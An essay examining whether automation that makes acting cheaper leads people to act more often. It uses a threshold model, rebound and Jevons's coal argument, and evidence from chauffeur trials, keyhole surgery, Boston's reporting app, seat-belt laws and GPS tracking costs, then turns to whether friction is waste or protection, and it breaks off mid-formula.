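# Does cheaper automated action make people act more often?

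## What acting costs, and how the cost bears on how often people act

Automation usually lowers the cost of acting. It can make an act cheaper, quicker, safer or less tiresome for the person who takes it. That person may then act more often, or may only change method, sending the same letters by a different route. The difference matters most when the act affects somebody else, as a missile strike or a demand for payment does. People who study such acts disagree about how often a lower cost leads to more of them, and about whether the old cost was a waste or a protection.

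A president who orders a drone strike no longer puts a pilot's life at stake, because the drone's crew sits far from the target. Barack Obama thought that this kind of risk had restrained him. Micah Zenko's *Obama's Long-Term Drone Concerns* quotes him as saying that special forces were less open to overuse "because the human element is still there". Knowing that the soldiers might not come back gave him "a solemnity and caution". The Intercept's *Obama Worries Future Presidents Will Wage Perpetual Covert Drone War* (2016) reports a later interview in which he said he never wanted to reach the point "where we're that comfortable with killing". Whether drones led to more force or only replaced other force is an empirical question. But the worry rests on the general idea that people act more often when they have less to lose by acting, and this idea applies equally to acts in which nobody dies.

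### The costs that automation can cut

The cost of acting is everything the actor gives up or risks by acting. Money is the easiest part to measure but often not the largest. Contesting a parking fine may be free, but a person may still let it go because the letter takes an evening to write and the answer takes two months to arrive. Soldiers and police officers also risk injury. Anyone who acts in public or signs for an organisation risks blame, which can mean a lawsuit, a lost job, or only the discomfort of having done the thing personally. Harm to others is separate from the actor's own cost, and it affects the actor's decision only as far as the actor cares about it or expects blame for it.

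A machine seldom cuts all these costs at once. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, argues that when software scores, ranks or checks things for an organisation, the price of one check may fall to almost nothing, but somebody still has to set the criteria, assemble the evidence, look at the exceptions and correct the errors. How often the organisation runs checks therefore depends, in Hill's view, on the total cost of a check it can use. The remaining work can be large even when machines do it. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, cites a study of software written by AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code repository). Repeated review of the code accounted for 59.4% of the text the agents processed.

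The effect also depends on which part of the act the machine takes over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, any of which can be partly or wholly automated. Automating the last makes the act cheaper but leaves a person to decide each time whether it is worth taking. If the choice is automated, somebody sets a rule or cut-off score in advance and the machine applies it to every case, so nobody decides case by case. Automating the first two functions reveals occasions for acting that nobody would have noticed. Hill's example is a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions and can now afford to check them all.

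### A threshold for acting

A simple model ties cost to frequency. Suppose that occasions for some act keep arising, and that acting on any one of them would bring the actor a benefit b. The actor goes ahead when b exceeds the cost c. The cost therefore fixes the threshold for acting, meaning the smallest benefit at which the actor finds the act worth its cost. If N occasions arise in a year, and F(c) is the share of them worth no more than c, the number of acts is

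N(1 − F(c)).

This assumes that nobody acts unless the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost, which *Economic Analysis of Criminal Law* (2014) counts as one of the central principles of the economic approach. The assumption is strong, particularly for a government or a large firm, where one person may get the benefit and another the blame. It also makes c the cost the actor perceives, which may differ from the true cost. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, describe evidence that drivers respond less to a more efficient car than to cheaper fuel, perhaps because they see the price of fuel whenever they buy it. Other studies in their review find no difference, or a stronger response to efficiency.

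If the benefits of 1,000 occasions run evenly from 0 to 100 and acting costs 80, people act on the 200 occasions worth more than 80, with an average benefit of 90. If the cost falls to 20, they act on 800 occasions, and the average benefit drops to 60. The 600 extra acts pull the average down because they are worth between 20 and 80, or 50 on average. People are no more careless than before, but the lower cost makes acting worthwhile for weaker reasons.

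Elasticity puts a number on the response. It is the percentage change in the number of acts for a one per cent change in their cost. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, give the standard formula, which has a minus sign in front so that the figure comes out positive when a lower price raises demand. Economists call demand elastic when the figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below. In the threshold model it works out as

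c · f(c) / (1 − F(c)),

where f(c) measures how thickly the occasions cluster right at the threshold. *A Class of Distributions for Linear Demand Markets* (2018) has the same expression for a buyer who takes one unit of a good if it is worth at least its price to her. The top of the fraction depends on the cases that a small change in cost would tip, and the bottom on the cases where people act already.

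For the even spread, the elasticity reduces to c / (100 − c), which is 4 at a cost of 80 and 0.25 at a cost of 20. Cutting the cost by 1% therefore brings 4% more acts at 80 and 0.25% more at 20. Many other spreads also have an elasticity that never falls as the cost rises. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) describes this property as particularly useful in pricing theory. Where it holds, the first cuts in a high cost bring the largest proportional response.

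A lower cost does not always make people act more often. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 occasions are worth 90 each and the other 800 are worth 10 each. At a cost of 80, people act 200 times, as before. Cutting the cost to 20 now changes nothing, because no occasion is worth between 20 and 80. Cutting it to 5 raises the number of acts from 200 to 1,000.

| Cost of acting | Acts, benefits spread evenly | Average benefit | Acts, 200 occasions worth 90 and 800 worth 10 | Average benefit |
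|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 90 | 200 | 90 |
| 50 | 500 | 75 | 200 | 90 |
| 20 | 800 | 60 | 200 | 90 |
| 5 | 950 | 52.5 | 1,000 | 26 |

The two halves of the table differ only in the occasions, since the machine and its price are the same in both. The size of a saving is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond unless one also knows how many occasions lie between the old cost and the new one, which usually nobody has measured. The second spread also makes it risky to extrapolate. Someone who saw no response as the cost fell from 80 to 20 could reasonably conclude that cost hardly mattered, and would then badly underestimate the response to the next cut.

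### When the extra acts are worth having

Acting more often can be good for the people who act. In the evenly spread example, cutting the cost of an act from 80 to 20 saves 60 on each of the 200 acts that people took anyway, or 12,000 in total. The 600 extra acts each bring an average benefit of 50 and cost 20, so they add an average gain of 30 each, or 18,000 in total. The cut therefore leaves the actors 30,000 better off.

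Suppose that every act also harms others by an amount h. The 200 old acts already did that harm before the cut, so the cut adds only the harm from the 600 new acts, or 600 × h. Total welfare rises only if this added harm is less than 30,000, which means h must be below 50.

Between 30 and 50, the extra acts together do more harm than good, but the saving on the old acts outweighs that harm, so the cut is still a net gain. People who praise the saving and people who complain about the extra acts can therefore both be right. Keeping the saving while preventing the least valuable extra acts would be better than either the old cost or the new one.

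The break-even harm can be much lower. With the uneven spread, cutting the cost from 20 to 5 saves 3,000 on the 200 old acts, and the 800 extra acts gain 5 each, or 4,000. The total gain is 7,000, or 8.75 per extra act, so the cut does net damage once h exceeds 8.75. When a cut adds many acts that are each worth very little to the actor, a small harm per act can outweigh the gains.

All this arithmetic puts benefit and harm on a single scale. That may be reasonable for a share trade, but nobody has the figures for a missile strike, and many people would object to measuring its benefit and harm on the same scale.

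### Substitution, rebound and Jevons on coal

A new method can become very popular without making people act more often. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons described a steam-driven coal ship that made 57 voyages to London in one year and delivered 62,842 tons with a crew of 21. The same work under sail would have taken sixteen ships and 144 hands. An observer who counted only steamers would have recorded 57 new voyages, although London might have received no more coal than before. Using a cheaper method in place of an older one is called substitution. The net increase excludes substitution and counts only the rise in all acts that serve the same purpose, by any method.

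Jevons, an English economist, was concerned with Britain's whole coal supply, which was finite. He argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase coal consumption, and he called the common view that they would make the coal last "wholly a confusion of ideas". He reasoned that an industry's coal consumption is the number of works multiplied by the coal burned in each. If a blast furnace needs less coal to make its iron, profits rise, new capital comes in, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the old ones save. In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount, and total coal consumption had then grown tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

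Jevons's history of the steam engine suggests that new uses appeared once engines became cheap enough to run. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers made engines ten or fifteen times as efficient in under a century, and unprofitable uses became profitable. Jevons expected the steam plough to be next, since it still cost about as much as horses. He left household fires out of the argument because a family that saves coal by putting up with a colder room doesn't make a ton of coal go further for anyone else.

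Economists now use "rebound" for the part of an expected saving that is lost because people do more of what became cheaper. Gillingham and colleagues give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A better model should save 10. If the owner runs it more and uses 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10%. When the rebound passes 100%, total energy use rises, which Jevons described and economists call backfire. For a small gain in efficiency, the rebound roughly equals the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.5 means losing about half the saving.

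The evenly spread example has a rebound of 100%. Cutting the cost of each act from 80 to 20 saves 12,000 on the old acts, but the 600 extra acts, at 20 each, use up the whole saving. If these costs were staff hours, the office would be as busy as before the machine came, but it would get more done. Gillingham and colleagues therefore do not treat rebound as a failure. People do more because they gain by it, and welfare falls only if the harm to others outweighs that gain.

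Backfire requires elastic demand, and Hull and Sattath work through a modern case. Bitcoin miners use large amounts of electricity on calculations that serve no other purpose, and some computer scientists propose that they do useful calculations instead. The mining reward would then act as a subsidy, lowering the price of useful computing for buyers. In one of the paper's examples, useful computing takes 1 unit of electricity and mining takes a quarter of a unit. After the switch, the price of useful computing falls by a sixth, and buyers, whose demand has an elasticity of 3 at the old price, buy 50% more. Total electricity use rises from 1.25 units to 1.5, although the change was intended to save a quarter of a unit.

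That result follows from an elasticity the authors chose for the example. For energy in general, Gillingham and colleagues find little support for backfire. Jevons's argument has nonetheless become popular with people who sell AI, and the company TypeSafe AI named its decision-making model Jev after him. Hill treats the company's expectation of many new uses as a hypothesis that could prove false. Organisations may have few checks they want but cannot yet afford, or the remaining costs may be much larger than the saving.

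### When somebody else pays

An act can also become cheaper for the actor without its total cost falling, because someone else pays. Economists call the response moral hazard, which means taking more risk, or acting more freely, because another party bears the cost. The standard example is health insurance. In *The economics of moral hazard*, a comment first published in 1968, Mark Pauly observed that a fully insured person demands medical care as though its price were zero. In a passage that Penn LDI, a health-economics institute, reproduces, he calls the extra demand "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". The cost of each patient's extra care is spread over everybody who buys the insurance, so no patient has a reason to hold back.

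In the threshold model, a saving and a transfer affect welfare very differently, even though the actor pays 20 either way and the number of acts rises from 200 to 800. Suppose the act still costs 80 and an insurer pays 60 of it. The actors gain 30,000, as before, but the insurer pays 60 on each of 800 acts, or 48,000. The combined loss is 18,000, before counting any harm to outsiders. With 1,000 customers who each have one occasion to act, the insurer would have to charge each a premium of 48 for cover that brings the average customer 30. Pauly drew the same conclusion in general terms, that people might well refuse such insurance at the price their own behaviour would make necessary.

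Automation can save part of the cost of acting and transfer another part to someone else. A program that writes a complaint saves its sender an evening, but the official who has to read the complaint may lose an hour that the sender never thinks about. Drones remove the danger to the pilot but not the danger to people on the ground. Judging a fall in cost requires knowing how much of it was saved and how much was transferred, which can't be worked out from the number of acts.

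### Why a rising count is weak evidence

Suppose a clinic telephones 500 patients a month to remind them of appointments, then buys a system that sends text messages. A year later it sends 700 messages a month and still makes 50 calls. The total has risen by only 250 because 450 of the messages replaced calls, although the supplier could advertise 700 new reminders. If the clinic also has a fifth more patients, it would have made 600 calls without the system, so the lower cost can explain only 150 of the extra reminders.

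Some of those 150 may have another cause too. In the model, the number of acts rises when c falls, but also when N grows or the benefit of acting rises. Wars, market panics and new laws raise both N and the benefit. A new machine may also change the act as well as its cost. Gillingham and colleagues stress that a more efficient appliance may also be smaller and fit windows that the old one did not, so people buy it and run it for reasons unrelated to efficiency. An organisation may also buy a machine because it already expects to act more often. Machines also keep records, so some acts that nobody used to write down will appear in the statistics for the first time.

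Jevons's own evidence has this weakness. His Scottish figures compare the periods before and after the fuel-saving furnace, in decades when Britain was also building its railways and would have wanted far more iron at almost any price. An earlier writer whom Jevons quotes on the growth of the iron trade attributes that growth only "in some part" to the furnace.

Better evidence comes from a cost that changes suddenly, for reasons unrelated to demand, and for some people but not for others like them. Comparing people who already face different costs is less reliable. Gillingham and colleagues report that studies comparing drivers who face different fuel prices at the same time tend to find much more elastic demand than studies using other sources of variation, probably because the drivers differ in ways the researchers cannot observe. Even if the total number of acts stays the same after the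 cost falls, the lower cost may have led people to act many more times than they otherwise would have, because occasions to act may have become rarer over the same period.

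## Two views on whether cheaper action brings more of it

Most people in this debate could accept the threshold model. They disagree about how many occasions are worth acting on at the new cost but weren't at the old one. Some expect many, because there are many acts people already want to take and would take at a lower cost (the release view). Others expect few, because people already act when they need to and a machine only changes the method (the substitution view).

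### Why a lower cost might release acts

The release view, that automation will make people act more often, follows from four premises. The first is that people want to do much more than they do. They put off letters and journeys, and they drive round the same pothole for years without telling the council. The second is that the expense, effort or unpleasantness of acting holds them back, rather than a lack of permission or opportunity. The third is that automation reduces the particular burden that holds them back. Cheaper fuel makes no difference to somebody who stays at home because she is afraid of driving at night. The fourth is that no new obstacle, such as a fee or a long queue, replaces the old one.

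In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) argue that people are likely to send government offices more requests when requests become easier to make. Individuals do not always weigh the benefit of a request against its burden, and some don't ask because they are ashamed of needing help, but Schmitz and colleagues think the model often describes whole populations accurately. They also cite work by Shahidi and others on how AI agents may lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting in markets. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps have applied similar reasoning to drones.

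### Why a machine might only replace older methods

People who hold the substitution view first ask what determines the number of acts. Often it is need, since a street has only so many broken lamps to report. It can also be law, which limits who may act and against whom, or politics, as when a government decides whether to fight a war. In other cases the limit is capacity, such as the number of surgeons or operating theatres.

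The view also assumes that people already act on nearly all the occasions that matter to them, even at the old cost. A cheaper method will then mostly replace the old way of doing what they already do. If the number of actions rises anyway, the need for them has probably grown. On this view, a high enough cost would stop almost any action, but people are not near that point.

People usually apply the substitution view to one field at a time. In *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to offices. People want a building at a comfortable temperature during working hours, and cheaper heating doesn't make them want much more building space. They expect factories and freight companies to respond strongly to lower costs, so the same person can hold the substitution view about offices and the release view about manufacturing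 and freight.

### Households with a chauffeur

In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) hired chauffeurs to simulate self-driving cars and test how much more people would travel when car travel became easier. Earlier simulations had predicted anything from 4% to 90% more vehicle miles, because the modellers had to assume how travellers would respond.

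Each of 13 households around San Francisco had a chauffeur for 60 hours in one week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and could run errands or take the car home without passengers. The service was free, but the household still paid for fuel and other running costs. The researchers tracked the car and one member of each household during that week and the weeks before and after.

Vehicle miles rose by 83%, from an average of 3,344 in an ordinary week to 6,118. Eleven of the 13 participants had more vehicle miles than usual. One retired woman, who had warned the researchers that she would make a poor subject because she mostly stayed in her neighbourhood, more than tripled her car travel. At first she attributed this to novelty: "I had a chauffeur so I wanted to use it!" But she added that she had made longer trips she had wanted to make for some time.

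Both of her explanations are plausible, and a one-week trial with 13 volunteers can't distinguish between them. The researchers recruited participants partly through a Berkeley Facebook group and word of mouth, and almost all of the participants had been to college. No comparison group went through the same weeks without a chauffeur.

Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* with 43 households around Sacramento, nine of which had the chauffeur for two weeks. This time vehicle miles rose by 60%. They also recorded who was in the car, so they could exclude trips the chauffeur made alone.

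| Change from ordinary weeks | All trips | Without trips by the chauffeur alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | +60% | +33% |
| Miles by all means of transport | +44% | +21% |
| Vehicle trips | +39% | +12% |
| Trips by all means of transport | +25% | +3% (not significant) |
| Trips of more than 20 miles | +75% | +50% |

The household members made hardly any more trips than before, but they travelled further per trip and went by car more often, making about 70% fewer trips by public transport. The chauffeur made most of the extra trips. Of the trips the chauffeur made alone, about two thirds were to fetch somebody or take the car home, often because parking was scarce, and only 17% were errands. Whether the experiment shows people acting more often depends on what counts as an act. It gives little evidence of more decisions to go somewhere, but a good deal of evidence of more car trips,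 which are what affect other road users.

One participant could not drive because of a disability. In an ordinary week, this person travelled about 200 miles by public transport and almost none by car. With the chauffeur, they travelled about 350 miles a week by car. About 200 of those miles replaced bus or train travel, so their total travel rose by roughly 150 miles a week, although their car travel rose by about 350.

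The larger study has some of the same weaknesses as the pilot. The researchers invited 862 households and recruited 50, and two thirds of the participants said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. A third admitted moving activities into the chauffeur week. Travel in the weeks before and after the chauffeur week did not differ significantly, either from each other or from an earlier survey week. That is somewhat reassuring, but a test on 43 households could miss a moderate shift. Leaving out trips that began or ended outside the region cuts the rise in vehicle miles from 60% to 44%. The increase is therefore still substantial after the obvious corrections, but nobody knows how much of it would last a year.

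### Gallbladder removals after keyhole surgery

Around 1990, surgeons began removing gallbladders through a few small cuts, guided by a camera, instead of through one large opening. The change lowered the risk and made recovery easier, but it didn't automate the operation, which a surgeon still performs every time. It is relevant to the release view because the operation became much less unpleasant for patients within a few years.

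Legorreta (1993) examined claims from a large American health plan. Between 1988 and 1992, the number of gallbladder removals per 1,000 members rose by 59%, from 1.35 to 2.15. The cost of each operation fell by 25.1%, but the plan's spending on gallbladder disease rose by 11.4% per member, which was backfire in money terms.

The study's best feature is its comparison with other operations. If doctors had become more willing to operate in general, or members had become sicker, other surgery should have increased too. Appendix removals, which are rarely optional, went from 0.76 to 0.73 per 1,000. Hernia repairs, which are about as discretionary as gallbladder removals, went from 2.01 to 2.19. Neither change was significant. Legorreta concluded that surgeons had begun to remove gallbladders in cases where they would previously have held off.

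That is good evidence of extra operations in one health plan, but weaker evidence that the increase would last. Some patients had probably lived with gallstones for years because they dreaded the large incision, and they may all have sought surgery at once. The price also fell for the insurer rather than for the patient, who would have cared more about pain and time off work. The 25% fall in cost and the 59% rise in operations therefore can't be used to calculate an elasticity.

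The response was much smaller in Alberta. *Cholecystectomy also on rise in Alberta* (1996), a letter in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reports that the province's rate rose 9% over about the same years, from 2.31 to 2.51 per 1,000, and then dropped slightly. Alberta's starting rate was above the American plan's final rate. Perhaps surgeons there were already operating on many of the patients whom American surgeons turned away until the new method arrived. This fits the threshold model, but the comparison is only suggestive, because an older population would also raise the starting rate.

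### Boston's app for reporting potholes

Boston residents have for decades used a telephone hotline to report problems such as broken street lamps and graffiti. In 2009 the city added a phone app. Schmitz and colleagues, citing a 2016 paper by Daniel O'Brien and others, write that the app led to a 33% increase in reports. That would be a clear example of release, since reporting a pothole by app takes almost no effort.

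This evidence is not enough to support the figure. *How Citizen Attachment to Neighborhoods Helps to Improve Municipal Services*, O'Brien, Offenhuber and colleagues' own summary of the 2016 research, describes a study of why people make reports and attributes no increase to the app. According to the City of Boston's *BOS:311 App*, the city also overhauled the hotline in 2008, only a year before the app appeared, so a simple comparison of earlier and later years would not separate the effects of the two changes.

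At first, the app increased requests to city hall by at most about 16%. Route Fifty's *Boston mobile app shrinks the distance between city and citizen* (2011) quotes one of the people behind the app as saying that 14% of requests came through it. If none of those requests would have been made by other means, the app added 14 requests to every 86. It could have had a larger effect later, as more people bought smartphones.

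O'Brien's later slides, the Boston Area Research Initiative's *The Urban Commons* (2019), give an estimated 5.74 reports each for people with the app and 1.95 for other users. But people with the app also expressed more concern for their community, and once O'Brien allowed for differences in attitude, the gap shrank from nearly four reports to about one. Most of the difference therefore came from who chose to install the app. The remaining report may be an effect of the app or of some other difference that the survey didn't measure.

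According to the slides, app users also went on to report more, for up to 14 months, after the city told them it had fixed what they reported. Such a message makes reporting seem more worthwhile without making it any easier.

### How much of an energy saving people use up

Energy researchers have measured rebound for decades and, like Gillingham and colleagues, usually find it is only partial. For road transport, He and colleagues cite a long-run figure of about 32%.

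Supporters of the substitution view can point out that most of the fuel saving remains after a rebound of 32%. But that rebound also implies an elasticity of about 0.3. If the elasticity stayed constant, halving the fuel cost of a mile would lead people to drive about a quarter more. The remaining saving is good news for people worried about fuel use, but it doesn't help those worried about accidents or noise from the extra driving. Evidence against backfire therefore doesn't rule out people acting more often.

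He and colleagues give the arithmetic for the break-even point. Suppose a new method cuts the energy used per unit of activity by a share η, and activity then grows by a share ε. Total energy use becomes (1 − η)(1 + ε) times what it was, so it rises only if ε is larger than

η / (1 − η).

If a new method uses 20% less energy per unit of activity, activity has to rise 25% to cancel the saving, and if it uses 50% less, activity has to double. The more efficient the new method, the harder it is for extra activity to use up the whole saving.

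The paper then applies this to AI in the American economy. In its model, full adoption leads commercial buildings to use slightly less energy, while industry and transport use more. The total rises by about 2.2 quadrillion British thermal units, or 6% of what the three sectors use now. This projection depends heavily on the rebound it assumes. No one has yet estimated rebound from AI in these sectors, so the paper uses figures from older technologies. Converting those figures more cautiously halves the increase. Evidence for entire industries is thin even without AI. A recent review cited in the paper found too little evidence to assume that efficiency gains reduce total industrial energy use.

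### Do safer cars make for riskier driving?

Safety equipment reduces the danger to the driver rather than the price of driving. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers had responded by taking more risks. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment required by law in new cars. Peltzman projected deaths from the pattern of earlier years, compared the projection with actual deaths, and concluded that the rules had saved no lives overall. In his figures over time, fewer people died inside cars, but there were more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. Comparisons between states did not show the same pattern.

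The projection is the weak point, because anything else that made the roads more dangerous in those years would look like a response to safety equipment. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav made a better comparison in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), because American states passed seat-belt laws at different times. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the federal road-safety agency had assumed, and no significant sign of more careless driving. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are the natural test for careless driving, since belts don't protect them and reckless drivers would kill more of them.

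The later study is more convincing on seat belts. Its smaller estimate of lives saved could reflect some extra risk-taking, but it could just as easily mean that the most dangerous drivers were the last to buckle up. Peltzman studied a whole package of equipment, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

The finding is evidence against a broad form of the release view, in which any fall in danger makes people act more freely. It is weaker evidence against the view in cases like that of the chauffeurs. A crash is unlikely on any one journey, so a seat belt barely changes how risky fast driving feels, and it doesn't make the journey more pleasant. Someone with a chauffeur notices the difference every time she leaves the house.

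### Where the views part

Whether acts are additional depends on what one counts and for how long. In the chauffeur study, the result differs between trips and miles. For surgery, the length of the count matters because a patient who has her gallbladder removed this year might otherwise have had it removed five years from now. In that case, her operation would look additional in any count that ended before the fifth year, even though it only happened earlier. Someone who holds the substitution view will therefore want many years of data before conceding that any acts were added.

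People who agree that some acts are additional may still disagree about how many. In Sacramento, vehicle miles rose by 121% for older participants and by 18% for families with children. The families' miles fell by 10% if trips the chauffeur made alone are excluded. School and work probably fix most of a family's travel, so the substitution view fits families well. The retired participants had free days and trips they had been avoiding. An average over both groups describes neither well, so a forecast for a new machine has to begin by identifying who will use it.

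People also disagree about whether the extra acts are worse than the old ones. In the simple threshold model, the extra acts are always worth less to the actor because everyone faces the same burden in acting. But that burden differs between people. Suppose an evening out is worth 70 to each of two neighbours and, on the same scale, the burden of the drive is 50 for one and 90 for the other, who is afraid of the dark road. If a chauffeur reduces both burdens by 40, the second neighbour starts going out, and her evening is worth as much as the first one's. Making action easier can therefore add acts by people who faced unusually high burdens, as well as acts of little value.

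Keyhole gallbladder surgery may have released some of the second kind. In *Increased rate of cholecystectomies performed with doubtful or no indications*, Pulvirenti, Toro and colleagues (2013) reviewed 831 keyhole removals at one hospital between 1999 and 2008 to see how many patients had been overtreated. All the operations took place after keyhole surgery was introduced, so the sample can't show how often surgeons operated for doubtful reasons before then. Removing a gallbladder early can also prevent a later emergency, which makes it hard to judge an operation by how ill the patient was at the time.

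If people act more often, someone may have to check more acts. A surgeon examines each patient before operating, so more operations bring more examinations. When a machine sends letters or approves payments, more acts don't automatically bring more checking, and the checkers may have the same number of hours for twice as many cases. On the substitution view, slow checking can itself limit the number of acts, because work queues until somebody approves it. This happens only if the organisation makes the acts wait for approval.

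Delegating an act may also weaken a person's restraint, apart from any saving in effort. Embarrassment in front of another person discourages people from acting, and a machine removes it. The chauffeur experiments hint at this effect because the chauffeurs were human. Some participants in the pilot felt guilty about sending a driver out with their dirty laundry. In Sacramento, one participant cancelled a late-night trip because she wanted the same young woman to drive her early the next morning. Seventy per cent of the Sacramento participants thought they would have used a real self-driving car more, but they were guessing about their own behaviour, and some were thinking of the 60-hour limit as well as the driver.

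The last disagreement is about how the people affected by the extra activity respond. During the experiments, everyone else in Sacramento and San Francisco drove as usual. If most households sent their cars home empty, traffic would slow down, which would discourage some of the extra travel. Public offices can also discourage requests deliberately, and Schmitz and colleagues list fees and limits on the number of requests among their options. Boston instead encouraged people to report problems. City hall had feared that its app would bring in too many complaints, according to i360Gov's *Boston's New App Rewards Citizens for Reporting Problems*, but that didn't happen, and the city planned to reward the people who reported most.

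## Two views on friction: waste or protection

People who agree that automation leads to more action can still disagree about whether the extra acts are welcome. Automation reduces friction, meaning the effort, delay or procedure between wanting to act and acting. Some people think friction is mostly waste and that removing it is good. Others think it also protected people by discouraging legal acts that nobody had a strong reason to take.

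### Forms, queues and unclaimed benefits

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean excessive or unjustified friction, such as a form that requires papers the office already holds. Since justified friction doesn't count as sludge, calling a form sludge doesn't prove that it is wasteful. Research on administrative burden, the difficulty people face in dealing with public offices, is more help in judging this because it examines what the friction consists of. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2015), whose classification Schmitz and colleagues adopt, distinguish learning, compliance and psychological costs. A widow who might qualify for help with her rent has to find out that the help exists (learning), fill in the forms, find the documents and meet the deadlines (compliance), and explain her circumstances to one official after another (psychological), which may be the worst part.

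The main complaint about such burdens is that they keep people from getting things the law already grants them. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, report that in 2012 only 42% of eligible older Americans received food benefits from the federal programme SNAP (formerly food stamps), compared with 83% of eligible people of all ages. The benefit came to about 15% of household income for those older people, so they had a good deal to gain by applying. Congress had decided that they should have the money and had not voted to deny it to people put off by the paperwork.

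The burden is also unequal. An afternoon of paperwork is a nuisance to someone with a printer and experience with official letters, but it may stop someone who struggles to read or works two jobs. Some behavioural economists argue that poverty itself uses up attention, so poor people more often fail to do things that would greatly help them. An hour in a queue also benefits nobody, whereas a fee at least gives the office money to spend.

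When people give up, the office has fewer applications to process and fewer benefits to pay. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate such burdens or deliberately maintain them. A government that thinks a benefit is too generous could ask the legislature to cut it. Using paperwork to cut spending instead avoids that debate, but the people who lose the benefit are those who struggle most with paperwork.

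### The price of following a car

The case for friction as protection is easiest to see in surveillance. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed, though for different reasons, that police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it on public roads for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Tracking a car for four weeks would once have required a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, an expense that only an unusually important investigation could have justified. In the threshold model, this expense kept police from tracking people they only faintly suspected.

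Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They priced an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and assumed secret tracking around the clock.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
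| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

Labour accounts for nearly all the difference in cost. A beeper still needs two agents in a car a few miles behind the suspect, while a GPS device needs two agents for an hour to fit it and another hour to remove it. The estimates leave out the equipment and the work of going through the data, so a month of useful tracking costs more than $240. But tracking with five cars costs 770 times as much as tracking with the device, and adding any plausible amount for data analysis would not close that gap.

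Bankston and Soltani build on the work of Harry Surden, a law professor who describes practical barriers of this kind as structural rights. If the police can't afford to follow someone, that person has much the same protection as if the law forbade it, until a new device removes that protection without any change in the law. Surden proposes that lawmakers add a legal barrier when a practical one disappears. Bankston and Soltani propose a rule for when courts should do so, under which using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less.

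Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. It also fits Alito's opinion imperfectly. Alito thought relatively short tracking on public streets acceptable, but the rule would cover even a single day of GPS tracking, which costs $10 an hour, compared with $113 for a beeper. A more basic objection, which the Supreme Court raised in a 1983 beeper case, is that such reasoning treats police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome efficiency but not a radical increase in police power without new limits on its use.

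That answer is reasonable, but it somewhat overstates how much the old cost protected people. High costs protect people only from searches that the police think aren't worth the money. A department determined to follow a political opponent could always pay for five cars, and the same expense protected plenty of criminals. To get a warrant, by contrast, the police have to give a judge a reason. The price list is therefore a better argument for replacing the lost cost with a legal rule than for making the police go back to five cars. The list also doesn't show that the police now follow more people. Bankston and Soltani cite a survey of more than 70 police agencies in which 83% used GPS tracking, but some of that tracking presumably replaced cars.

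Engineers sometimes add friction on purpose. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) discusses systems designed to be slower or more wasteful than necessary, including a stock exchange that sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable. A simpler example is a phone that locks for a minute after a wrong code. The owner loses a minute now and then, but a thief trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would need about a week. The delay works because it holds up the thief thousands of times longer than the owner, a difference few forms or queues achieve.

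### Do ordeals keep out the right people?

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an unpleasant application process, which economists call an ordeal, might screen applicants well enough to be useful. Suppose a benefit is worth $150 and takes ten hours to claim. Someone who could earn $8 an hour gives up $80 and applies. Someone who could earn $25 an hour would give up $250, so she doesn't apply. The office has kept out the better-off person without investigating anyone's income. The process wastes ten hours of the poorer person's time, but if the office saves enough by not paying better-off people, the same budget can do more for people in need.

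*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that the same model gives the opposite result when the ordeal demands mental effort instead of time. If a confusing form takes the low earner 25 hours and the high earner only four, claiming costs the low earner $200 and the high earner $100, so only the high earner applies.

People may also misjudge what they would gain. In the model that Finkelstein and Notowidigdo use, a person sees a benefit B as

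(1 + ε)B,

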